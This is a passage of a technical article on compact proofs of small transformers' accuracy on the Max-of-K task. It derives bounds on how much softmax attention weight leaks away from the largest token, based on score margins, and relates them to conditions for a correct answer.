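# Treating softmax attention as picking one token in compact proofs: error bounds from score margins

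## The model, the task and what a compact proof has to show

A compact proof shows that a particular trained neural network reaches at least a stated accuracy, and checking the proof takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the approach on very small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Its proofs build on mechanistic interpretability, the practice of reverse engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. Knowing the algorithm lets a person reason about inputs in large groups instead of one at a time, which makes the proof shorter.

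Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, is awkward to handle in a proof because it always attends at least a little to every token. The proof would be much shorter if it could treat attention as picking one token. The accuracy lost by doing so depends on numbers computable from the model's weights.

### Softmax attention and hard argmax

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary: pieces of words in a language model, whole numbers in the models discussed here. The network turns the token at each position into a vector (a list of numbers). From each of these vectors the attention layer computes three more, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying with matrices that the network learned in training. To produce its output at position i, the layer compares the query from position i with the key from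 every position j. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d. The result is the score that query i gives key j:

score(i, j) = (query_i · key_j) / √d

A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, n))]

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer's output at position i is the weighted average of all the value vectors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definitions for newcomers, along with a common addition, the causal mask. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are 0 and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

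If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their softmax weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token gets only two thirds of the total, and no finite scores would give it everything, because an exponential is never 0. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that softmax weights cannot be exactly 0 without masking, or exactly 1 unless there is only one position.

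The weights can still get close to picking one token. Dividing the three scores by a "temperature" of 0.25 before applying softmax turns them into 8, 4 and 0, which gives weights of about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring token's weight approaches 1. This limit is called hard argmax, or hard attention. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) includes a lemma on how low the temperature must be for a given error, which depends on the difference between the two highest scores. The models below have no temperature setting, but widely spaced scores have the same effect as a low temperature.

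Hard attention needs a convention for ties. It can put all the weight on the leftmost of the top-scoring positions, put it all on the rightmost, or split it equally among them. The equal split suits a task like finding the largest number in a list, because if the number 50 occurs twice, it makes no difference which copy the model reads.

### The Max-of-K models

Gross and colleagues chose a task called Max-of-K, in which the input is a list of K whole numbers and the correct output is the largest of them. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary has 64 tokens and there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They settled on K = 4 because it was the longest list for which they could still run the model on every input, which gave them the true accuracy to compare their bounds with. They deliberately used a toy task because formal reasoning takes a lot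 of computation, and they wanted to know whether it was possible at all to reason formally about a model's behaviour with less computation than brute force.

The network is a very small transformer with 8,320 learned numbers. It has one attention layer with one head (a single set of query, key and value matrices), vectors of length 32, and none of the further processing layers that a language model would have. Each training run used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and took under an hour on one processor. Runs with 151 random seeds produced 151 different models, with a mean accuracy over all inputs of 0.9992 ± 0.0015 (here and below, ± gives the standard deviation across models). A model with an accuracy of 0.9992 still gives the wrong answer on roughly 13,000 lists.

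Written out, the whole computation is short. Let E[t] be the learned vector for token t and P[i] the learned vector for position i. The model starts from x_i = E[t_i] + P[i] at each of the four positions. It gives its answer at the last position, so the token there, t_4, supplies the only query that matters, and the causal mask hides nothing from it. Write W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the attention head's four matrices, and U for the matrix that converts a vector of length 32 into 64 logits, one number per possible answer. The model's answer is the token with the highest logit. The logits are

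logits = Σ_i weight_i · (x_i W_V W_O U) + x_4 U

and the weights come from softmax applied to

score_i = x_4 W_Q W_Kᵀ x_iᵀ / √32

Interpretability researchers have standard names for the three parts of this formula. The expression for the scores is the QK circuit, which determines where the last position attends. The expression x_i W_V W_O U is the OV circuit, which determines what attending to position i adds to each logit. The remaining term, x_4 U, is the direct path, by which the last token affects the answer without passing through attention.

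Each x_i mixes a token with a position, and Gross and colleagues separated the two. They took the average P̄ of the four position vectors, counted it as part of every token's vector, and kept only the deviations P − P̄ as the positional part. The model then comes down to five tables of numbers:

| Table | Belongs to | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | QK circuit, tokens | (E + P[4]) W_Q W_Kᵀ (E + P̄)ᵀ | 64 × 64 |
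| EQKP | QK circuit, positions | (E + P[4]) W_Q W_Kᵀ (P − P̄)ᵀ | 64 × 4 |
| EVOU | OV circuit, tokens | (E + P̄) W_V W_O U | 64 × 64 |
| PVOU | OV circuit, positions | (P − P̄) W_V W_O U | 4 × 64 |
| EU | direct path | (E + P[4]) U | 64 × 64 |

The score of the token at position i is exactly the sum of an entry of EQKE and an entry of EQKP, divided by √32.

### What the trained models do

Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the same research team, sums up the learned algorithm as "Attend More to Bigger Tokens & Copy". The measurements support this description, though imperfectly.

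In EQKE, scores rise steadily with the size of the key token and hardly depend on the query token (the table is close to a matrix of rank one). On average, the score goes up by 1.236 ± 0.056 when the key token goes up by 1. Since softmax exponentiates scores, a token gets about exp(1.236) ≈ 3.44 times the weight of a token that is smaller by 1. Position matters much less. The entries of EQKP average 0.31 ± 0.18 on the same scale, and when Gross and colleagues set the whole table to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. For practical purposes, then, the order of the list doesn't affect where these models attend.

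The copying happens in EVOU, a table whose row t lists what attending to token t adds to each of the 64 logits. Copying means that the largest entry in row t is the diagonal one, for t itself. The average off-diagonal entry is 21.68 ± 0.83 below the diagonal entry. However, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for tokens above about 6.6 ± 1.2, so attending to a smaller token can favour some other answer. This failure can matter only when the largest token in the list is one of these small tokens. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, about 0.014% of the inputs (the paper prints 0.012%), are drawn entirely from the seven smallest tokens.

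The remaining terms are small. PVOU is negligible, and the entries of the direct path average 2.54 ± 0.20 in absolute size, compared with differences of more than 20 in EVOU. The direct path slightly favours larger answers, which makes sense because larger numbers are more often the maximum, and more weakly favours the token in the query position.

All of this is good evidence about how the models work, but it isn't a guarantee, because it rests on averages and on inspection of heatmaps. The average difference can be 21.68 even if a few entries have a difference that is tiny or has the wrong sign, and setting a table to zero tests only one replacement out of many.

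### The parts of a proof

The theorem that Gross and colleagues want for each model has the form

true accuracy ≥ b

where the accuracy is the share of all 64⁴ lists that the model gets right, each list counting equally. Their proofs have two parts. C is a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a number. Q is an ordinary mathematical argument that, for every model with this architecture, the number C returns is never higher than the model's true accuracy. To get a theorem about one model, run C on its weights. The output is b, and the proof consists of Q together with a complete record of that run.

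Q has to hold for every set of weights, including those of a model that learned nothing, so a mistaken interpretation cannot lead to a false theorem. Suppose someone designs C around the finding that scores grow with token size, then runs it on a model where they don't. C will return a low number, perhaps 0, which is a valid but useless bound. Interpretability helps in choosing a C that takes little compute and still returns a high number.

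Almost all of the proof's length is the record of running C. Q takes a few pages whatever the model, which is less than it would take to print the weights. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the amount of computation C requires. They consider both how this grows with the size of the vocabulary, the list and the network, and how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) C needs on the actual models. They measure the bound's tightness as b divided by the true accuracy, so a tightness of 1 means that the bound equals the true accuracy.

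One gap in the rigour is that Q is an argument about exact real numbers, while a computer runs both C and the model in rounded arithmetic. Closing this gap requires a further proof that the rounding errors are small. Gross and colleagues think existing methods can supply that proof, but they leave the work for later.

The shortest proof is the null proof, in which C ignores the weights and returns 0. This bound is valid because no model has an accuracy below 0, and it requires no computation. The brute-force proof is at the other extreme of length. C runs the model on every list and returns the fraction it gets right. Q is then trivial because C computes the accuracy itself, and the tightness is exactly 1. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴. That is feasible for lists of four numbers, but each additional number multiplies the count of lists by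 64. The estimate rises to 2⁵⁴ operations for lists of five, 2⁸⁶ for ten and 2¹⁴⁸ for twenty. The figure for twenty is around 2⁷⁰ times the number of operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

Compact proofs fall between these two extremes, where shortening a proof tends to loosen its bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which examines the method from the perspective of philosophy of science, describes this as a tension between an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. In the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This proof is much shorter than brute force because C evaluates softmax only on lists with at most three different numbers, and Q extends the result to all other lists, but the bound is somewhat looser. The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still, with even looser bounds.

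### Worst-case substitution, and bounds that come to nothing

A shorter proof has to leave something out and still be valid. It can do this through worst-case substitution, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". Wherever C doesn't keep track of some part of the model, it replaces that part with the value that hurts performance most. If the model would still give the right answer with that value, it must also give the right answer with the real one. Setting a component to zero, as in the EQKP test above, doesn't guarantee this.

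Consider, for example, the positional table PVOU, a list whose largest token is m, and a wrong answer r. The difference PVOU[i, r] − PVOU[i, m] is the amount by which attending to position i favours the wrong answer. The model averages the four differences using the attention weights, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. C can therefore use the largest difference and ignore the weights. The bound stays valid, and because the entries of PVOU are so small, this loosens it only slightly.

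The same step, replacing the weighted average by its worst term, fails for EVOU. The term most favourable to a wrong answer comes from a token other than the largest, because attending to 12, for example, raises the logit for 12. Using that term alone amounts to assuming that the model gives no weight to the largest token. Such a model would answer wrongly, and Gross and colleagues note that the resulting bound is 0%.

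A bound like that is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be informative. A bound of zero is the clearest case, but there is no sharp line between vacuous and useful bounds. A program that always answered 63, without looking at the list, would be right on about 6% of inputs, so a guarantee of 5% for a Max-of-4 model doesn't show that the model does any better. Vacuous bounds have remained a problem since the 2024 work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate compact proofs from automatically extracted features instead of writing them by hand. It obtains useful bounds within a single layer of a small language model, but none for the whole model.

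### Why softmax is the obstacle

Tables are enough for the rest of the Max-of-K model. The model answers correctly when the correct logit is higher than every other, and the difference between two logits is a sum of contributions from the OV circuit and the direct path. One can compute the tables once, look up the entries and bound each contribution separately.

Attention weights can't be split up this way, because the softmax denominator includes every token in the list. Suppose each step in token size raised the score by exactly the average, 1.236, and position had no effect. In the list 17, 30, 41, 42, the 42 would get about 77% of the weight. If the 41 were a 40, the 42 would get 92%, and if it were a 31, the 42 would get all but about a millionth. The 42 has the same score in all three lists, so no table with one entry per token, or per pair of query and key, can give its weight. An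 exact table would need an entry for every combination of tokens, which is equivalent to the brute-force proof.

The same coupling makes the worst case hard to find. Gross and colleagues point out that a token whose value vector does less for a wrong answer, per unit of weight, can be the more dangerous companion for the largest token, because it may draw more weight. As a made-up example, suppose attending to the largest token favours the right answer by 20, and the list contains one other token. Candidate A favours a wrong answer by 10, but its score is 6 below the top. Candidate B favours it by only 2, with a score 1 below the top. The right answer leads by 19.9 with A in the list, because A gets about a quarter of a percent of the weight, but by only 14.1 with B. To rank the candidates, a proof has to consider score and value together, and the ranking can shift with the other tokens in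 the list.

The obstacle is much smaller for lists in which the largest token's score is far above every other score. The exponential of that score then makes up nearly the whole denominator, so swapping one small token for another barely changes the weights. For these lists, a proof does not need the exact weights if it has an upper bound on the other tokens' total weight.

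## How the score margin limits the weight on other tokens

A proof that treats attention as picking one token must first specify that token, called the target token. For a Max-of-K model, it is the largest number in the list. The score margin, γ, is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token in the list. The leaked weight, ε, is the total attention weight on all tokens other than the target. Hard argmax would make ε zero. Softmax makes ε positive unless every position holds the target, but we can put an upper limit on ε using only γ and the length of the list.

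### Deriving the bound

Suppose the list has n positions and the target token occupies just one of them, with score s. Its softmax weight is

exp(s) / [exp(s) + sum of exp(score_j) over the other positions]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s) leaves only differences between scores:

weight on target = 1 / (1 + R), where R = sum of exp(score_j − s) over the n − 1 other positions

R is the weight that the other positions draw together, in units of the target's own weight. If R is 0.5, for example, the target gets two thirds of the total and the rest of the list gets one third. The leaked weight is whatever the target doesn't get:

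ε = 1 − 1/(1 + R) = R / (1 + R)

By the definition of γ, no other score is higher than s − γ. Each of the n − 1 terms in R is therefore at most e^(−γ), and R is at most (n − 1)e^(−γ). Since R/(1 + R) rises with R, putting in the largest possible R gives an upper bound on ε:

ε ≤ (n − 1)e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ)) (the full bound)

The denominator is greater than 1, so leaving it out gives a weaker but simpler bound:

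ε ≤ (n − 1)e^(−γ) (the simple bound)

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* proves its temperature lemma the same way. It writes the weight on the other tokens as R/(1 + R), drops the denominator, and replaces every term of R with the largest one.

For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, then n is 3, the margin γ is 1, and softmax puts 33% of the weight on tokens other than the top-scoring one. The full bound on this weight is 42% and the simple bound is 74%. If the scores are 8, 4 and 0, the margin is 4 and the weight on the other tokens is 1.8%. The full bound is then 3.5% and the simple bound is 3.7%.

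The derivation doesn't assume that γ is positive, so the full bound still holds when another token outscores the target and γ is negative. It is not much use in that case, because with four positions and γ = −1 it permits a leak of 89%. Both bounds on the leak fall as γ rises, so a proof can use a lower bound on the margin in place of its exact value. This matters for compact proofs because finding one lower bound that holds for thousands of lists takes much less computation than working out the margin of each.

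### When the bound is exact and when it is loose

The full bound is exact when every other token scores exactly γ below the target, because every term in R then equals e^(−γ). So no formula using only n and γ can improve on the full bound.

Such ties occur in practice, at least in hand-designed transformers. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes several ways for an attention layer to look up the entry at a chosen position. In the most direct one, the query's dot product is 1 with the key at the chosen position and 0 with every other key. If these scores go into softmax unscaled and the input has 1,000 positions, the leaked weight is 999e^(−1) / (1 + 999e^(−1)), or about 99.7%. The chosen position therefore gets only about 0.3% of the weight, even though it has the highest score.

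The simple bound is 1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ) times the full bound. When the full bound is 5%, the simple bound is about 5.3%. At γ = ln(n − 1), which is about 1.10 for four positions, the simple bound reaches 100% while the full bound is 50%. For any smaller margin, the simple bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

Even the full bound can be well above the true leak, because it treats every other token as if it scored as high as the runner-up. For the list 17, 30, 41, 42, at the average slope of 1.236 per token, the 41 gets 23% of the weight and the two smaller numbers get almost none. The full bound is 47%, because it counts three tokens as close as the 41. At least one token scores exactly γ below the target, so the true leak is at least e^(−γ) / (1 + e^(−γ)), and the full bound is at most n − 1 times this. The bound can therefore be too high by a factor of at most three for lists of four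 numbers, but for an input with a thousand positions the factor could be close to a thousand.

### Picking a token and picking a position

In the list 50, 12, 50, 31, the target token occupies two positions. A proof that attention picks a single position would have to treat one 50 as the target and the other as a competitor. Their scores are nearly the same, so the margin would be about 0 and the full bound would be 75%. Better training wouldn't help, because the token contributes equally to both scores.

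The problem disappears if the proof asks only that attention pick a token. If two positions carry the same value vector, their contributions to the layer's output add up to that vector times their combined weight, however softmax divides the weight between them. Attention that is split between the two 50s still reads "50". (The small positional parts of the two vectors differ, but a proof can bound those separately.)

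The derivation needs only a small change. Let c be the number of positions that hold some token other than the target, so that n − c positions hold copies of it. If every copy scores at least s and every other token scores at most s − γ, then the copies contribute at least (n − c)·exp(s) to the softmax denominator, and the others contribute at most c·exp(s − γ). The leaked weight is the others' share of the total, so

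ε ≤ c·e^(−γ) / (n − c + c·e^(−γ))

With a single copy, c is n − 1 and this is the full bound again. If the list has no other tokens, c and the leak are both 0. The bound rises with c, so a proof can safely assume a single copy instead of keeping track of how many there are.

The bound holds even if copies of the same token have different scores, as long as we measure γ from the lowest-scoring copy. In the trained models, their scores generally do differ, because the positional part of the score can separate two 50s by a few tenths.

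The largest number occurs exactly once in 96.9% of the possible lists (16,257,024). It occurs twice in 512,064 lists, three times in 8,064, and four times in 64. A proof that required attention to concentrate on one position could not cover the 3.1% of lists with a repeated maximum, however good the model was.

The sub-cubic proofs by Gross and colleagues contain this bound, though they don't state it in this form. The proofs group lists by the largest token, the token in the query position and the number c. For each group, they apply softmax to an artificial list in which n − c positions hold the largest token and the other c positions share a single score. When that score is the highest any smaller token could have and the positional terms are zero, the weight on the c positions equals the right-hand side above.

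### How much leaks in lists of four numbers

At 1.236 per token, the score margin is 1.236 times the distance between the largest number and the nearest smaller one. Putting this into the bounds, with positional terms left out, gives the following limits on the leaked weight:

| Distance | Score margin γ | Largest number occurs once (c = 3), simple bound | Largest number occurs once (c = 3), full bound | Occurs twice (c = 2) | Occurs three times (c = 1) |
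|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 87.2% | 46.6% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.47 | 25.3% | 20.2% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.71 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4.94 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

When the largest number appears only once, the total attention weight on other tokens is at most about 47%, 20%, 7% and 2% at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Once this bound is small, increasing the distance by 1 divides it by roughly 3.44.

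The leak reaches 47% only when the other three numbers are all one below the largest, as in 41, 41, 41, 42. Only 252 lists have this form. The leak is large because the weights of the tied tokens add up. Together, m tied tokens draw as much weight as one token whose score is ln(m) higher. Three 41s are therefore equivalent to one 41 with 1.10 added to its score, which leaves the 42 ahead by only 0.14. In a list of five numbers, at the same slope, four 41s would take 54% of the weight from a single 42.

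Lists in which the nearest smaller number is exactly one below the largest are more common, at 6.1% of all inputs. In most of them, the other tokens get considerably less weight than the table allows, since usually only one of the other numbers is that close. However, a bound based only on γ and c is the same for 17, 30, 41, 42 as for 41, 41, 41, 42.

These percentages are calculated from an average slope, but a proof about a particular model must use the smallest margins in that model's table of scores.

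### The margin needed for a given leak

A proof often needs the bound in the other direction: how large must the margin be to keep the leak below some chosen ε? Solving the full bound for γ gives

γ ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

and the simple bound gives the slightly stricter γ ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln(1/ε). The lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* takes the stricter form, with the margin divided by the temperature (in effect 1 for the Max-of-K models). When the target has several copies, ln(c/(n − c)) replaces ln(n − 1).

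| Positions n | Margin for a leak of at most 10% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.30 | 5.69 | 8.01 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 6.79 | 9.10 |
| 100 | 6.79 | 9.19 | 11.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.10 | 11.50 | 13.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.01 | 18.41 | 20.72 |

For lists of four whole numbers and a slope of 1.236, a score margin of 5.69 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between numbers. The largest number must therefore be at least five above every other number to guarantee that the other tokens get less than 1% of the attention weight, and at least seven above to guarantee less than 0.1%.

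The required margin grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of positions. Multiplying n by ten raises the margin by about 2.3, roughly the same increase as cutting the allowed weight on other tokens to a tenth. This is because, in the worst case, the other n − 1 positions all have the same score, and together they have the same effect as one token with that score plus ln(n − 1).

To keep the leak below a fixed level, the margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. A margin of 5.69 limits the leak to 1% with four positions but allows up to 77% with 1,000. If the scores stay within a fixed range from −S to S, every other position gets at least e^(−2S) times as much weight as the target. The target's weight is then at most 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2S)), which shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer.

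This dilution is a central difficulty in theoretical work on transformers. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues start from a result Michael Hahn proved in 2020 about softmax transformers whose parameters and position vectors stay bounded however long the input is, and whose other operations can't amplify small differences without limit. In such a network, changing one symbol of a length-n input changes any output by at most order 1/n. Hard attention has no such restriction, so to imitate it on inputs of every length, softmax needs something that grows with n, such as a factor that multiplies the scores.

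Yang and colleagues' general theorem on imitating hard attention contains the same logarithm as the inverted bound. It multiplies the scores by a factor of order (1/γ)·log(n·x/γ), where n is the input length, x is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is greater), and γ is the smallest gap between top scores and the rest on inputs of that length. The 1/γ term usually contributes more than the logarithm, because they report that gaps in hand-built hard-attention transformers tend to shrink with length, like 1/n or 1/n³. The Max-of-4 models don't have this problem because their inputs always have four positions.

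### Published bounds and what they assume

Several papers prove bounds of this kind, mostly to show what softmax transformers can compute in principle, but they measure the error differently. One common measure is the L1 distance between the softmax weights and the hard-attention weights, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all positions. It equals 2ε, because the weight missing from the target is counted once at the target and again at the positions that receive it. The universal-approximation lemma uses the largest difference at any one position, which is ε when the target occupies a single position.

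The bound with the fewest assumptions requires only that every score is either equal to the highest or at least γ below it. Yang and colleagues credit a result for this case to Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. The result compares softmax with the version of hard attention that splits the weight equally among tied positions. Doubling the simple bound gives an L1 distance of at most 2(n − 1)e^(−γ), slightly less than the rounded-up 2n·e^(−γ).

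This bound permits repeated maxima, which can occur in Max-of-K, but only when their scores tie exactly. Suppose the positional terms make one 50 in the list 50, 12, 50, 31 score 0.3 higher than the other. The gap is then 0.3, between two copies of the same token, and the bound on the L1 distance comes to more than 4, although the L1 distance between two sets of weights can't exceed 2. Measuring the margin from the lowest-scoring copy of the maximum token to the highest-scoring other token avoids this problem.

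The two definitions also measure from different scores. The gap is measured down from the highest score, so it is always positive. Yang and colleagues point out that every hard-attention transformer has a positive gap at each input length, because there are only finitely many inputs of that length, so one of their gaps is the smallest. The score margin is measured from the score of the token that the task requires, so it can be negative. If a badly trained model gave 12 a higher score than 50 when the task required 50, the gap would be positive and the margin negative, and we could tell only from the margin that the model was attending to the wrong number.

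The factor of n in the general bound disappears when the scores keep falling. Yang and colleagues consider scores that drop by at least γ with every step away from the target's position, to the left and to the right, a shape they compare to a ziggurat, or stepped pyramid. R is then at most

2(e^(−γ) + e^(−2γ) + e^(−3γ) + …) = 2e^(−γ) / (1 − e^(−γ))

for an input of any length. The leaked weight is therefore at most 2e^(−γ) / (1 + e^(−γ)). They state the result for the layer's output, which differs from hard attention's output by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest absolute value at any position. With γ = 3 that factor is 0.2. If the values are zeros and ones, standing for false and true, an error this small still lets the next part of the network round the output to the right one. The general bound at γ = 3 would permit a leak of 98% with 1,000 positions.

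Yang and colleagues can rely on the ziggurat shape because they design the scores, adding a small bonus for position and then multiplying the results by a factor that grows with n. But a Max-of-K input can have its numbers in any order, so the two highest scores can be at opposite ends of the list, as in 42, 3, 17, 41.

The idea is still useful if the steps follow the ranking of scores instead of the order of the list, since softmax doesn't depend on the order of the positions. In a list of four different numbers, each number is at least one below the next larger one. At the average slope, R is then at most r + r² + r³ with r = e^(−1.236), and the leak is at most 28.5% instead of 46.6%. For longer lists, the leak stays below r, or 29%, as long as all the numbers are different. About 91% of Max-of-4 inputs consist of four different numbers. The argument can fail for the other 9%, because repeated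 smaller numbers, such as the 41s in 41, 41, 41, 42, share a step. A proof could use the better bound on most lists, but it would have to treat lists with repeats separately.

When the two highest scores are close together, no bound based on the margin between them can be small. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* has a separate statement for this situation. Let δ ≥ 0 be the difference between the two highest scores. If the third-highest score is at least ln(n − 2) + ln(1/ε) below the highest, then every softmax weight is within ε of a mixture that gives 1/(1 + e^(−δ)) to the top position, e^(−δ)/(1 + e^(−δ)) to the runner-up and nothing to the rest. (In this statement ε is the error of the approximation, not the leaked weight.)

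For the list 17, 30, 41, 42, a mixture of the two highest-scoring tokens describes the attention far more precisely than the margin does. The mixture gives 77.5% of the weight to the 42 and 22.5% to the 41. It is accurate to within a millionth because the third-highest score, which belongs to the 30, is 14.8 below the 42's. The margin alone guarantees only that the tokens other than the 42 get at most 47% of the weight.

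As before, repeated tokens limit the lemma because it counts positions. In 17, 41, 41, 42, the third-highest score belongs to the second 41 and is only 1.24 below the top, so the guaranteed accuracy is a useless 0.58. If the largest number occurs twice, as in 17, 30, 42, 42, the lemma works well, describing a nearly even split between two positions that both contain 42. If it occurs three times, as in 17, 42, 42, 42, the third-highest score is about level with the highest and the lemma guarantees nothing, even though hardly any weight goes to the 17. Counting tokens instead of positions would fix both failures. In the first example, the two 41s would count as one token with ln(2) ≈ 0.69 added to its score.

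Near-ties are also more harmful in Max-of-K than in the setting for which the lemma was written. In that setting, attention chooses among closely spaced points on a number line, and the two that nearly tie are neighbours, so a mixture of them is still a good approximation. In Max-of-K, the tokens 41 and 42 are also neighbours, but the model must give one exact answer, and attending to the 41 raises the logit for 41. With 22.5% of the weight on the 41, the model's answer depends on how much each token's value vector raises the logit for its own number.

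## From a small leak to a guaranteed correct answer

A proof that the model answers correctly has to combine the bound on the leaked weight with bounds on how strongly each token's value vector favours right and wrong answers. Trying the proof without the bound on the leak shows what that bound contributes.

### The worst case when the weights are unknown

Gross and colleagues open their cubic proof with a warm-up theorem about weighted averages. Take any numbers v_1, …, v_n and any weights w_1, …, w_n that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Then

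smallest v ≤ w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n ≤ largest v

Subtracting the smallest v from the average leaves the sum of w_i·(v_i − smallest v). No term of that sum is negative, so the average is at least the smallest v. The same argument shows that the average is at most the largest v. It equals one of these bounds when all the weight falls on the smallest or the largest value.

Now let v_i be the amount by which attending to position i favours some wrong answer over the right one. Suppose this is −20 for the largest number in the list and +30 for one of the others. The theorem places attention's total contribution somewhere between −20 and +30, and a proof that knows nothing else about the weights must allow for +30. The same happens for almost every list, which is why this step gives the 0% bound for EVOU. (Lists such as 50, 50, 50, 50 can escape, since they contain no other token, but there are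 only 64 of them.)

The theorem is too general because it covers weightings that softmax never produces. A model with finitely many inputs can produce only finitely many weightings, as Gross and colleagues point out. They therefore look for a set that contains all of these but is much smaller than the set of all possible weightings. The worst case in this set should still put as much weight as possible on the worst tokens, and it should take little computation to find.

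The score margin gives a simple set of this kind, which contains every weighting that puts at least 1 − ε on the target token, where ε is the upper bound on the leak. This rules out giving all the weight to the worst token, so the worst case now puts 1 − ε on the target and the remaining ε on the worst other token. If ε is 0.2 in the example above, attention contributes at most 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 30 = −10, so it favours the right answer by at least 10.

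### What the leaked weight carries

A small leak is not enough to guarantee a correct answer. If 1% of the weight goes to a token that favours a wrong answer by 3,000, that token contributes 30 to the wrong answer, which outweighs the 19.8 from the target. But even a leak of 60% does no harm if the other tokens have the same value vector as the target.

Let v_t be the target token's value, which hard attention would output exactly. Copies of the target contribute nothing to the difference between this and softmax's output, so

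softmax output − v_t = sum of weight_i · (v_i − v_t) over the other tokens

The weights in this sum add up to ε, so the size of the error is at most ε times the largest difference between another token's value and the target's.

The ziggurat lemma of Yang and colleagues uses the largest absolute value instead. Two values of size at most V differ by at most 2V, so this kind of bound is 2εV. It is never smaller than the bound based on differences and can be much larger. If the target's value is 100 and the only other value is 101, a leak of 10% changes the output by 0.1, which is exactly the difference bound, while the absolute bound is 20.2. Adding the same amount to every value changes the absolute bound but not the error, because the hard and soft outputs shift equally. Differences also suit a model that picks the highest logit, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change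 its answer.

Yang and colleagues consider a transformer that has to look up a position number. The value at position j is j itself, so the largest value grows with the length of the input, and so does any error bound based on the values' absolute sizes. They give position j the score γ(2tj − j²), where t is the position to look up. These scores peak at t and fall with the square of the distance from it, so the score is γ lower one step away and 4γ lower two steps away. For γ of at least 1, they prove that the output is within (3/2)e^(−γ) of t, however long the input is.

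With 1,000 positions and γ = 3, this gives an error of at most 0.075. The ziggurat lemma applies to the same scores but allows an error of about 199, because it multiplies by the largest value, 1,000. Multiplying the leak by the largest difference can still give about 90. The special lemma gives a much smaller bound because it pairs each difference with its own weight, and the positions with the most distant numbers get almost no attention. A bound that keeps only the largest difference loses this pairing but takes much less computation. The condition for Max-of-K also gives up the pairing to reduce computation.

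### Value lead, value spread and side terms

For Max-of-K, what matters about a token's value vector is how far it favours a wrong answer over the right one. Let m be the largest number in the list and r a wrong answer. In the table EVOU, the difference EVOU[t, r] − EVOU[t, m] is positive if attending to token t favours r over m. Three numbers then describe everything outside the attention weights:

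- The value lead, D, is how far attending only to m favours the right answer over the best wrong one. It is the smallest value of EVOU[m, m] − EVOU[m, r] over all wrong answers r.
- The value spread, B, is the most that attending to any other token can favour a wrong answer. It is the largest value of EVOU[t, r] − EVOU[t, m] over all tokens t smaller than m and all wrong answers r.
- The side terms, s, are the most that the direct path and the positional terms together can favour a wrong answer. One can bound them by adding the largest difference EU[t_4, r] − EU[t_4, m], for the last token t_4, to the largest difference PVOU[i, r] − PVOU[i, m].

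The copies of m have a combined weight of 1 − ε, and each unit of that weight changes a wrong answer's lead by at most −D. The other tokens have a combined weight of ε. Applying the warm-up theorem to these tokens alone shows that each unit of their weight adds at most B. Everything else adds at most s. For every wrong answer, then,

logit of the wrong answer − logit of the right answer ≤ s − (1 − ε)D + εB

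If the right-hand side is negative, the right answer has the highest logit, so the model is correct. The algorithm in the sub-cubic proofs ends by computing this expression.

Rearranged, the right-hand side is −(D − s) + ε(D + B). With perfect attention to the target, the right answer would lead by at least D − s. Each unit of leaked weight can reduce that lead by as much as D + B, because the target loses the weight and a harmful token gains it. The condition for a correct answer is therefore

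ε < (D − s) / (D + B)

An upper bound on ε is enough for the proof here, provided that D + B is positive. If D + B were negative, which is unusual in a model that copies, every other token would favour the right answer more strongly than the target does, and leaking weight to those tokens would help.

The condition is somewhat pessimistic because the three worst cases can involve three different wrong answers. For the list 12, 50, 31, 20, the 12 favours the answer 12, the direct path may favour the 20 in the last position, and the closest rival when attending to the 50 may be a third answer, so no single wrong answer would benefit from all three. Checking each wrong answer separately, with its own D, B and s, would give a tighter condition but take more computation. Gross and colleagues note that working with differences between logits allows either approach.

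### The margin that the condition requires

The condition limits the leak, and the bound from the score margin can show that the leak stays within the limit. With c positions holding tokens other than the largest, and K − c holding copies of it, that bound is equivalent to

ε / (1 − ε) ≤ c·e^(−γ) / (K − c)

The correctness condition has a similar form. Since 1 − ε and ε add up to 1, we can divide the side terms between them and write the condition as ε(B + s) < (1 − ε)(D − s), or

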